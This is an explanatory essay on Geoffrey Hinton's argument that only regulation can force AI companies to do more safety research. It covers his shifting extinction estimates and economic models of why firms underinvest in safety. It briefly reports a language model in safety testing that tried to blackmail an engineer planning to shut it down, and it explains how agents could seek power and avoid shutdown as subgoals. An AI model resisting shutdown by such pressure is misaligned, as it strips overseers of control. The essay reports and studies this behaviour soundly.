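# Geoffrey Hinton on the invisible hand, AI safety and regulation

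## What Hinton said on the Today programme

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who spent most of his career on artificial neural networks. These are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units, loosely as a brain does. Today's chatbots and other leading AI systems are neural networks, and since 2023 Hinton has been among the best-known people warning that such systems could escape human control. On 27 December 2024, he argued on BBC Radio 4's Today programme that the profit motive would not be enough to make large companies develop AI safely, and that only government regulation could force them to do more safety research. Safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to keep them under human control, rather than to make them more capable.

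A reader could accept only half of that argument. An economist, for example, might agree that the market pays for too little safety research but still think that courts or insurers could fix this without a regulator.

In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a neural network that could identify objects in photographs more accurately than any earlier system. Google bought their start-up the next year, and Hinton then divided his time between the company and the university, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In May 2023 he resigned from Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how his words reflected on the company. He said at the time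 that he had not left to criticise Google, which he thought "has acted very responsibly". In October 2024 he and the Princeton physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for the discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible.

Today is Radio 4's morning news and current affairs programme. Over Christmas, guest editors each choose the themes for one edition. The guest editors for 24 to 31 December 2024 included Irene Tracey, vice-chancellor of Oxford University, and Sir Sajid Javid, a former Conservative chancellor of the exchequer, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Mariah Carey to make radio presenting debut during BBC's festive schedule*. Javid made AI the main theme of his edition, according to BBC Radio 4's *Bonus*, a podcast episode about his guest edit. Hinton's interview was broadcast on Friday 27 December, seventeen days after he collected his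 Nobel medal in Stockholm.

### The remark and its record

Most headlines were about the odds Hinton gave of AI wiping out humanity and his comment that the technology was moving faster than he had expected. He also said three sentences about markets and governments. He began with the worry that the invisible hand "is not going to keep us safe". He then said that "just leaving it to the profit motive of large companies" would not be "sufficient to make sure they develop it safely", and called government regulation "the only thing that can force those big companies" into carrying out more safety research.

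The wording comes from press reports of a live broadcast, not a BBC transcript. The progressive American news site Common Dreams, in *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations to Stop Technology From Wiping Out Humanity*, printed the second and third sentences as direct quotations. It quoted only the words "the invisible hand" from the first sentence and paraphrased the rest. Macao News, in *AI's 'godfather' thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more likely* (2024), reported a different line from the interview, in which Hinton said he firmly believed that governments "need to force the big companies" to do much more safety research. According to Macao News, he said this after someone suggested that the technology would turn out well for humankind, to which he replied, "I hope you're right to feel that way".

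The two reports have no full sentence about regulation in common, so it would be unwise to conclude much from a small word. "Force" is more reliable than the rest of the wording because both outlets report it and Hinton had been using the same verb for the same purpose since at least June.

### Adam Smith's phrase

The invisible hand is an image from the Scottish economist and philosopher Adam Smith, who used it only three times in his surviving works, most famously in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith describes a merchant who invests in domestic industry because he thinks it safer, and in whatever line of business will yield the most. The merchant is thinking only of his own security and gain, but he also adds to the whole country's income. Smith wrote that the merchant is "led by an invisible hand" towards a result he never intended.

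Smith thought that people seeking their own gain often serve the public in this way, but not in all circumstances. In the same book he defended restrictions on the notes that private banks could issue, and compared them to the law requiring party walls to stop fire spreading between houses. He conceded that both rules interfered with people's liberty, but argued that governments ought to restrain the liberty of a few when it might "endanger the security of the whole society".

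In the twentieth century, economists and politicians began using "the invisible hand" as a general label for markets left to themselves, and for the belief that competition will turn private profit-seeking to the common good without anyone planning it. Hinton used the phrase in this sense. He was therefore disagreeing with the modern idea and hardly with Smith, whose defence of laws requiring party walls is a fair precedent for the regulation Hinton was asking for.

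Competition gives a company good reason to protect its customers, who can go elsewhere. But the "us" in Hinton's sentence means everyone. He was worried about systems more intelligent than people getting out of control, which would endanger even people who never bought anything from the company that built them.

### What he claimed

Hinton's claim that the profit motive is not "sufficient" is fairly modest, since it would be wrong only if the profit motive could ensure safety on its own. Someone can accept the claim and still believe that the profit motive leads companies to make their products a good deal safer, because a company will lose users if its chatbot insults or misleads them.

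Hinton took it as given that the big companies should be doing more safety research. He did not say on the radio how much more, though elsewhere he has asked for a third of their computing power. His reason for asking for research rather than a ban is clearest from a telephone call two months earlier, on the night he learned of his Nobel Prize, published by Nobel Prize Outreach as *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). He said in that call that everybody knows the remedy for climate change, which is to stop burning carbon, but politicians lack the will and large companies are unwilling to give up big profits, whereas nobody yet knows the remedy for AI. A government can order a factory to fit a filter because filters exist. If Hinton is right, no equivalent exists for a machine more intelligent than its makers, so the most useful thing a government can demand is research to find one.

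His third claim, that *only* regulation can *force* the companies to do more safety research, is by far the boldest. A single clear counterexample would refute it, such as an insurer or a large customer that made an AI company spend more on safety than it wanted to. The claim also depends on what counts as regulation. A law that makes companies pay for the harm they cause doesn't force them to do research, but it may give them a strong reason to, and Hinton did not say whether he would count it.

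People often shorten Hinton's remarks to "only regulation will keep us safe", which is a different and larger claim. The Common Dreams headline comes close to that claim by describing Hinton as demanding strict regulations to stop AI from wiping out humanity. The word "strict" is the outlet's and appears in none of the quotations. Macao News similarly writes in the summary at the top of its article that without greater regulation, AI could wipe out humanity within a generation.

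The short version of what Hinton said assumes that the extra research would succeed and that the companies would use its results even when doing so cost them money or time. He asserted neither. In the October telephone call he said he wished he had "a sort of simple recipe" that would make everything okay. Three weeks before the broadcast, in an interview published as Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he called it crazy to say that all will be fine, and equally crazy to say that the machines will inevitably take over. He wanted "a lot of basic research" on whether people can stay in control. He thinks the answer may be no, so he was hardly promising that regulation will deliver safety.

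In the sentences the two outlets quote, Hinton named no law. He could have cited the European Union's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump was expected to rescind, or the state AI safety bill that California's governor had vetoed in September. Hinton has proposed specific rules since then, but in this remark he said only what regulation should achieve.

He also did not have much faith in the governments he was appealing to. In June 2024 he had described American politics as "sort of paralyzed" and complained that every country writing rules for AI exempts its military from them. Macao News reported that he feared governments were not up to the job, and that he gave climate change as an example of the world failing to cooperate against a shared threat.

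### How the argument took shape

Hinton had been making this argument for at least six months. In June 2024, he told an audience at Collision, a technology conference in Toronto, that governments were "the only thing powerful enough" to make the big companies put significant money into safety experiments, according to Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms to run 'lots of safety experiments'* (2024). He wanted researchers to experiment on systems "not quite as intelligent as us" while people were still in control. This was a more specific demand than the one he made on the radio.

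In the October telephone call, the interviewer, Adam Smith, asked Hinton about Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists agreed in 1975 to limit experiments with recombinant DNA without waiting for a government to force them. Hinton called it a good model and said it was impressive that the scientists had managed to agree. But he expected this to be a lot harder with AI, because AI has many more practical applications than the cloning techniques the biologists were trying to control. His reply suggests why he put little weight on voluntary restraint, though it doesn't show that such restraint must fail. The more uses a technology has, the more people stand to lose money by holding back. In the same call he said that governments could make the big companies spend far more of their resources on safety research, so that a company like OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could not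 put it "on the back burner".

Later the same day, 8 October, at a University of Toronto news conference for its new laureate, Hinton said that many of the best young researchers should work on AI safety, and that governments should force large companies to provide the computing facilities those researchers would need (University of Toronto, *In his words*, 2024). This was slightly different from his proposal on Today, which was that the companies themselves should do more research. Under the second proposal, they would supply the computing facilities, and some of the researchers might work elsewhere. The difference matters because a company that runs its own safety research also chooses the questions and decides what to publish. Hinton does not seem to have seen the two proposals as competing.

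In the most widely reported remark of the news conference, Hinton joked that he was particularly proud that one of his students had fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The student was Sutskever, by then OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had joined three other board members in removing Altman in November 2023. Sutskever soon regretted it, and Altman returned within days. Hetzner (2024), in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud his …*, reported for Fortune that when a reporter asked Hinton to explain, he said Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits". Hetzner also noted that a former leader of OpenAI's safety team had accused Altman of starving the team of resources.

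In his Nobel banquet speech on 10 December, Hinton widened his criticism from one man to a type of company. The speech, which BetaKit printed in full in *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits" in Nobel Prize acceptance*, separated the near dangers of AI from a distant one. He wanted governments and international organisations to give forceful attention to the near dangers, which were mass surveillance, phishing, engineered viruses and weapons that choose their own targets. The distant danger was the creation of beings more intelligent than people. "We now have evidence", he said, that if companies driven by short-term profits create them, "our safety will not be the top priority". He asked for urgent research into how to prevent such beings from wanting to take control, but did not say who should do it or pay for it, a question he addressed in his remark on Today.

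Hinton did not tell the banquet guests what the evidence was. Judging by his October comments, it was probably OpenAI's conduct. One company's conduct is limited evidence for a general claim about profit-seeking companies, especially since he had praised Google's behaviour the year before.

At about the time of the broadcast, Hinton also backed Encode, a non-profit that had filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop a restructuring of OpenAI that would end its original non-profit's full control of the business, according to The Logic's *Hinton blasts OpenAI's bid to become for-profit firm*. Musk's suit tried to hold a company to its founding commitments through the courts rather than through regulation, so Hinton's support for it is a little at odds with the word "only".

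## The extinction odds and the pace of progress

The headlines in December 2024 came from an exchange in the same interview. Hinton had previously put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten. Asked whether he had changed his mind, he said, "Not really, 10% to 20%". Javid said, "you're going up", and Hinton answered, "If anything". Some outlets reported in their headlines that he had shortened the odds of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years, and Macao News said he thought a catastrophe had become more likely.

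A 10% chance is 9 to 1 against and a 20% chance is 4 to 1 against, so the headlines had some basis. But Hinton began by saying that he had not really changed his estimate, and he conceded an increase only when Javid suggested one. He had already given the same 10 to 20% range earlier in 2024, in a question session with METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems. The thirty years came from the press reports, not from either of his answers.

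### The mother and the baby

Hinton worried because he knew of very few cases in which something less intelligent controls something more intelligent. His one example was a baby controlling its mother.

There are other cases, but few are reassuring. Voters and company boards regularly direct people cleverer than themselves, but the gap in intelligence is small, and those people need their salaries and can go to prison. Some parasites with no intelligence change their hosts' behaviour, but natural selection had a very long time to produce that ability.

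The baby is also an odd example of control, because it doesn't outwit anyone. It gets its way because its mother already cares about it. If that is the right explanation, the danger depends on what a superintelligence (an AI much more capable than people at almost every mental task) would want, as well as on the intelligence gap. Hinton has moved towards this view. By August 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he had turned his exception into a proposal that developers give AI models a "maternal instinct". "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said.

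He went further in a September 2026 interview with the Atlantic, as *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports. Hinton imagined asking an AI to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could have a better world to live in. In this example, more intelligence makes the machine safer, provided it cares about what people meant. Hinton said the main concern of AI systems at present is to achieve whatever goal they are given.

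Even if AI were successfully given a maternal instinct, people might not remain in charge, just as a baby has no say in where the family lives. Hinton accepts this, and told the Atlantic that a benevolent superintelligence would often take control anyway "because that's the way to get stuff done". His proposal is therefore mainly a way for people to survive losing control.

He has a better argument than the shortage of examples. He explained it to the journalist Nicholas Thompson in July 2025, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, must be able to set smaller goals to reach a large one, just as a traveller from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Gaining power and staying switched on both help with almost any goal, so an agent could seek them without anyone having designed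 it to. As evidence, Hinton cited a language model that had tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off. This happened in safety testing, so it shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often one would in ordinary use.

### The estimates since 2023

In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Hinton how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He laughed and said somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", then added that it was "not inconceivable", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. He has given numerical estimates many times since, but they don't all refer to the same thing.

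At the METR session he said that he himself thought the risk was more than 50%. He did not usually say so because other people thought it was lower, and he found 10 to 20% plausible after taking everyone's opinions into account. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, he explained the range in a similar way, placing himself between two people whose positions he considered extreme. Yann LeCun, with whom he shared the Turing Award, thinks people will stay in control because they will build obedient machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is confident that superintelligence would kill everyone. The best-known number in the debate is therefore partly an average of other people's views, and it could stay the same even if Hinton's own opinion changed a great deal.

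Estimates also differ in which event they cover. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), short for probability of doom, and some of them mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. In April 2025 Hinton put the risk that AI would eventually take control from humans at 10 to 20%, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. He had given the same range for extinction, although people might survive a takeover. He may think that almost every takeover would end in extinction, but it seems more likely that the range is too rough to separate the two.

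On 9 September 2026, BBC Newsnight asked Hinton whether there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, as the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had just said publicly. Hinton replied that a 10% chance "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quoted this but also wrongly reported that he had put the probability at "over 10%". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Business Insider, added in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) that he thought it would be silly to say 1%. Hinton also said that he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten years or less.

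A few days later, Hinton told ABC radio in Australia that the honest range was well above 1% and well below 99% (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

| Date | Occasion | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS | "Not inconceivable" | AI wipes out humanity | None given |
| Before December 2024 | Earlier estimate, raised on Today | 10% | AI catastrophe | None given in the exchange |
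| 2024 | METR question session | Above 50% (own view); 10–20% (allowing for others' views) | Existential threat | None given |
| 27 December 2024 | Today | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years, in press reports |
| April 2025 | CBS | 10–20% | AI takes control | "Eventually" |
| July 2025 | Session with Nicholas Thompson | 20% | AI "devours all of us" | 20 years |
| 9 September 2026 | BBC Newsnight | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
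| September 2026 | ABC radio, Australia | Well above 1%, well below 99% | AI escapes human control | None given |

Hinton's answer to ABC was much the same as one he had given in April 2025, although it looks like a retreat from 10%. In the CBS interview that month, he put the chance of a takeover at more than 1% and less than 99%, and called any more exact figure a wild guess, according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. In September 2026, Axios quoted him as telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", but did not say when he had made the remark.

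The periods make more difference than the headlines suggested. Suppose that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is *r*, the chance of a catastrophe within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, and solving for *r* gives the following:

| Estimate | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 10% over 30 years | 0.35% |
| 20% over 30 years | 0.74% |
| 20% over 20 years | 1.11% |
| 10% over 10 years | 1.05% |

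The yearly risk can therefore triple while the estimate stays at 10%. If the yearly risk implied by the Newsnight figure held for thirty years, the total would be 27%. Measured from the top of Hinton's 2024 range, the yearly risk rises by only about two-fifths. On these assumptions, his yearly figure had already reached its present level by July 2025.

This doesn't reliably measure how his fears have grown, because Thompson and Newsnight suggested the periods of twenty and ten years and he agreed to them. A constant yearly risk is also unrealistic, because most of the danger he describes would begin only when AI became more intelligent than people. If that happened sooner, the same overall danger would fall within fewer years. But Hinton also believes that research done beforehand could reduce the danger. Less time for research should therefore raise his overall figure, unless he thinks the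 research has gone better than expected or that 10% was never precise enough to need changing.

### The case against the number

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use. In September 2026 he told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science", adding, "All of his predictions have been wrong" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). That month he also said it was irresponsible to predict that AI could destroy humanity within a few years (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). Nvidia would lose money if governments slowed AI down, but that doesn't mean he is wrong about the figure.

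Hinton has made at least one bad forecast. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, within five years. He admitted to Thompson that he had been wrong by "about a factor of three" and partly blamed the conservatism of the medical profession. Taken literally, the correction moves the date to about 2031. The mistake matters here because it shows that he paid too little attention to how slowly institutions adopt a technology that works.

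But Huang's "all" goes too far. Hinton has also been wrong in the other direction, since he used to expect general-purpose AI to take longer than he now thinks it will. Poor forecasts about jobs are a reason to distrust his 10%, but not to replace it with zero.

LeCun considers every such estimate a wild guess, but he told Axios that he thinks AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In 2025 Thompson summarised two of LeCun's arguments to Hinton. The first is that language models cannot become powerful enough to be a threat, because they learn mostly from text, have no internal model of how the world works and cannot plan. The second is that they are unlikely to turn against people unless someone designs them to. Hinton replied that the models were improving on all those fronts. The first argument has become harder to defend as AI agents have begun to carry out long tasks and,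 in 2026, to break into other companies' computers. The second is still unresolved, and it matters more, because a very powerful machine that reliably did what people intended would not escape their control.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to any use of such probabilities in policy. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argued that forecasters have no reliable way to estimate them. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of earlier fires, but there are no records of earlier superintelligences and no accepted theory from which to calculate the answer. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and nobody has a track record of forecasting events of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base costly restrictions on these estimates.

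Hinton concedes most of this. He told Thompson that the numbers were "all just gut feelings". According to Constantin, he told the Guardian in October 2026 that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. "If, for example, you're told there was a 10% possibility of a bus crashing," he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". He added that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance".

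The bus comparison assumes the number that Hinton's critics dispute. Someone who refuses a bus can also usually wait for another, whereas refusing AI would mean giving up benefits, including medical ones, that Hinton himself expects. Still, hardly anyone would board a bus with a 1% chance of killing everyone on it, so his point holds even at a much lower estimate than his own. It fails if LeCun is right that the chance is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection most weakens the case for policies that depend on the exact figure, such as a ban that would be justified at 20% but not at 1%. A requirement to do more safety research is relatively cheap, and part of its purpose would be to replace the guesses with better estimates.

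### How fast AI has moved

Hinton also told Today that AI was developing "much faster than I expected", and that most experts thought AI smarter than people would arrive within "the next 20 years". An earlier interview supports the first remark. In March 2023 he told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but that it might now take "20 years or less", according to Futurism's *It's not inconceivable*. He had therefore changed his forecast at least 21 months before the Today interview, where he gave about the same figure.

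The estimate fell more sharply afterwards. In July 2025 Hinton told Thompson he was worried that the futurist Ray Kurzweil might be right to expect superintelligence by 2029. In September 2026, another 21 months after the Today interview, he told ABC that most experts expected AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade. The outer limit had therefore moved from the end of 2044, twenty years after the Today interview, to 2036, about eight years earlier. Both limits are based on Hinton's impressions of expert opinion, not survey results.

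Progress in mathematics illustrates some of what changed. In 2025 Thompson asked Hinton about *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study in which Apple researchers gave AI models increasingly difficult logic puzzles and found that the models broke down on the hardest. Some readers took this as a sign that the models could not really reason, but Hinton thought it showed only that they weren't yet very good at it. Fortune (2026) reported that about a year later, an AI proved a result posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply to it. Hinton considered the proof a landmark.

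Hinton expects AI to keep improving even if developers run short of new text to train on. The Go-playing program AlphaGo began by imitating human experts, then far surpassed them by learning from games against itself. In mathematics, an AI can similarly propose conjectures, test them and learn from its failures. Hinton thinks language models could do something similar with their beliefs in general. A model could reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, and developers could use the contradiction to train it without any new data. This is plausible, but a contradiction doesn't reveal which beliefs are wrong. Many beliefs about the world can be corrected only through observation, whereas a mathematical proof can be checked step by step.

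Hinton's remark on Today doesn't imply that AI research is accelerating, because progress can be much faster than someone expected without getting faster from one year to the next.

Experts disagree more about how much time remains than Hinton's summary of their opinion implies. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of human control, as Axios noted in September. In November Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, said at the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. His warning was considerably more urgent than anything Hinton had said on *Today* two years before.

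## Whether the profit motive produces enough safety research

If Christiano is even roughly right, there is little time left for safety research, so it matters how much of it companies will do without being forced to. Hinton usually makes his point about the profit motive in a sentence or two, but economists have worked out in more detail why he might be right.

### Costs that fall on others

An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who profit from it, such as the smoke from a factory. Externalities could hold back safety research. In a hypothetical example, a company worth $1 trillion is building an AI system with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and a $20 billion research programme would remove the risk. The programme would save society $100 billion on average. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so the programme would save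 it only $10 billion on average, and it won't fund the research if it cares only about profit.

This company is careful and knows the odds exactly, but it underspends because $90 billion of the expected damage falls on other people. If the damage is years away, the company has even less reason to pay, since an owner who expects a 10% annual return would value a $10 billion loss ten years away at about $3.9 billion today. Hinton does think owners are impatient. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*, he said that for the companies' owners, "short-term profits" drive the research, while the researchers mostly follow their curiosity.

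The example fits an expensive disaster better than extinction, which would kill the owners too. They would then lose more than their shares, but their lives would still be a tiny fraction of those at risk.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimated what society as a whole ought to spend. If *s* is the share of national income that goes on reducing the risk, the best *s* satisfies:

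*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Jones first tried cautious inputs. He set the risk at 1% and effectiveness at 0.01, meaning that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level. He set the value of life at 180, because US agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three gives 0.018, or about 1.8% of national income. His full model gave 15.8% on his main assumptions, and an average of 8.1% across ten million simulations with varied assumptions. None of these figures includes the value of future generations. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," he told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school.

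In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or because spending did too little to reduce it. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to do useful safety research could therefore accept Jones's model and still conclude that companies spend enough. Jones also didn't model the companies' own choices. He wrote in his conclusion that their actions clearly have "huge externalities", but he didn't derive this from the model.

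Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even at the very low odds they attribute to LeCun. They called present underinvestment "colossal" and cited an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because a share of publications isn't a share of spending, but the gap is large enough that their conclusion probably holds.

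Even a company that bore the full cost of its own accidents might do too little safety research, because its findings would also help its rivals. Suppose a method of detecting deception by AI models would cost $3 billion to develop and be worth $1 billion to each of five companies. Together they would gain $2 billion, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to wait for another to publish it. The inventor could license the method to recover some of the cost. If it kept the method secret instead, its rivals' models would remain more dangerous than they needed to be.

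### The race

Competition can make companies do less safety research even when this is bad for the companies themselves. Suppose that two companies, A and B, share a market worth $100 billion in profits. If both do thorough safety research, each earns $50 billion. A company that cuts its research can release models sooner, and takes $80 billion of the market if its rival doesn't do the same. But each company that cuts also creates a risk of an accident that would destroy trust in the whole industry, which costs both companies $10 billion on average. These illustrative figures give the following profits, in billions of dollars:

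| | B keeps its safety research | B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its safety research** | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 70 |
| **A cuts it** | A 70, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

If B keeps its research, A earns 70 by cutting its own and 50 by keeping it. If B cuts, A earns 30 by cutting and 10 by not cutting. A therefore earns more by cutting, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both cut and earn 30 each, though a rule requiring both to keep their research would have given them 50 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Jones used the term for the AI race in his interview with Gilson.

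Hinton made much the same argument in June 2024, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*. He doubted that companies would voluntarily set aside so much of their computing power for safety, but thought they might not object "if all of them had to do it", because the burden would then fall on every company alike.

Yet the companies often do object. In April 2025 Hinton complained to CBS News that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation, and CBS reported that the labs supported regulation in general but had mostly opposed the rules lawmakers proposed. They may have feared that foreign rivals would escape those rules, or thought them badly written. Or they may expect to suffer little from cutting safety research, because most of the harm would fall on others. In that case they would object to a rule even if every rival had to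 follow it, and Hinton's remark was too optimistic.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams also feel some enmity towards one another, measured by *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where it minds as much as it would a disaster.

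Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Lowering safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the benefit equals the cost:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

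If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If two teams feel only half as much enmity, they choose complete safety. Surprisingly, if the original two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead.

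In this model a disaster hurts the teams themselves, so the race is dangerous even without harm to outsiders. But the model has a single winner and no customers, and in it, being safer always slows a team down. Real companies sell one AI system after another to people who can remember how the last one behaved.

### The case for the market

A business that uses an AI agent to handle its accounts wants the agent to follow instructions and report honestly on what it has done, so an agent that cheats is a worse product. Much of the work of making AI do what people intend is therefore ordinary product development, and companies will pay for it without encouragement.

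Safety research has even led to products. In 2017 Christiano and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were among the researchers who showed how to train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. They did this work as part of an effort to make AI safer, and the method later helped turn programs that only continued a piece of text into chatbots that people would pay for.

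Concern for its reputation can also lead a company to delay a product without doing much safety research. Hinton told BNN Bloomberg that Google had chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept them for internal use because it didn't want them to say prejudiced things and damage its good name. This caution ended when OpenAI caught up, and Google "couldn't help getting involved in an arm's race". Hinton added that Google wasn't doing much work on safety at the time.

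Amodei makes the most ambitious argument that competition can improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, which Hinton had used to make the opposite point.

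Some evidence supports this. According to TIME, Anthropic was the first lab to commit to designing safety measures in proportion to a new model's risks before training it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later made similar commitments. But the rivals copied a policy, which isn't the same as doing more research. Amodei also has an interest in believing that his company's success makes the industry safer. He concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that a company speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

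A bigger problem is that customers can punish only the failures they notice. A business soon finds out if an agent gets its invoices wrong, but it has no way of knowing whether a much more capable successor would try to escape human control. Companies will therefore tend to pay for research on everyday reliability and neglect research on loss of control, which worries Hinton most. This would matter less if the methods that make today's agents reliable also worked on a superintelligence, but it would be rash to count on that.

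### Hinton's third and the companies' figures

Hinton usually states his demand as a share of compute, the computing power that companies use to train, run and study AI models. He told BNN Bloomberg in June 2024 that companies should use 20 to 30% of it to study how AI might escape human control, and told CBS in April 2025 that the share should be "like a third". Hemmadi (2023) reports in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* that Hinton joined more than twenty academics in October 2023 in asking for at least a third of budgets to go to safety and ethics. Hemmadi adds that Hinton and Bengio had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one. The figure has varied too much to be the result of a calculation, and it is best read as a demand that companies make safety one of their main activities.

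CBS asked the labs in 2025 how much of their compute went to safety research, and none gave a number. Anthropic gave one the following year, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

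| Date | Share for safety | Share of what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 20% | Compute OpenAI had secured by then, over four years | Pledge |
| October 2023 | At least 33% | Budgets, with ethics included | Academics' demand |
| June 2024 | 20–30% | Compute | Hinton's demand |
| April 2025 | About 33% | Compute | Hinton's demand |
| July 2026 | About 6% | Anthropic's research and development compute | Company's estimate for one week |

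Hinton's third would be more than five times Anthropic's 6%, and the real gap may be wider because Anthropic left out the compute that serves its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one leading lab's accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went on something other than serving paying customers. If a lab spent 73% of its compute budget on research and development, 6% of that would be 4.4% of the total.

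The 6% is rare and useful evidence because it measures research effort directly, but it is only a rough measure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training the most advanced models, so the share doesn't reflect all of its safety effort. For example, a researcher who spends a month thinking about how to detect deception uses almost no compute. The figure also covers only one week at a company that advertises its caution, so it may not represent other labs.

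In Gan's economic model, a lab starts with 5% of its compute going to safety, and the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Moving compute from customers to safety research, with more of it moved early on, cuts that chance to 51%. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers lose services equal to 11.5% of what they would have received during the period of rapid progress. These results depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, so they can't settle whether a third of compute is the right amount. They do show why a company might hesitate, since the compute has to come from paying customers or from the effort to build better models.

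OpenAI's pledge was the closest any company had come to Hinton's figure, but the 20% applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its compute then grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work in May 2024, after its two leaders left, one of whom accused Altman of starving the team of resources. When CBS asked nearly two years into the pledge, OpenAI gave no number. That doesn't prove it broke the promise, but it left outsiders unable to check.

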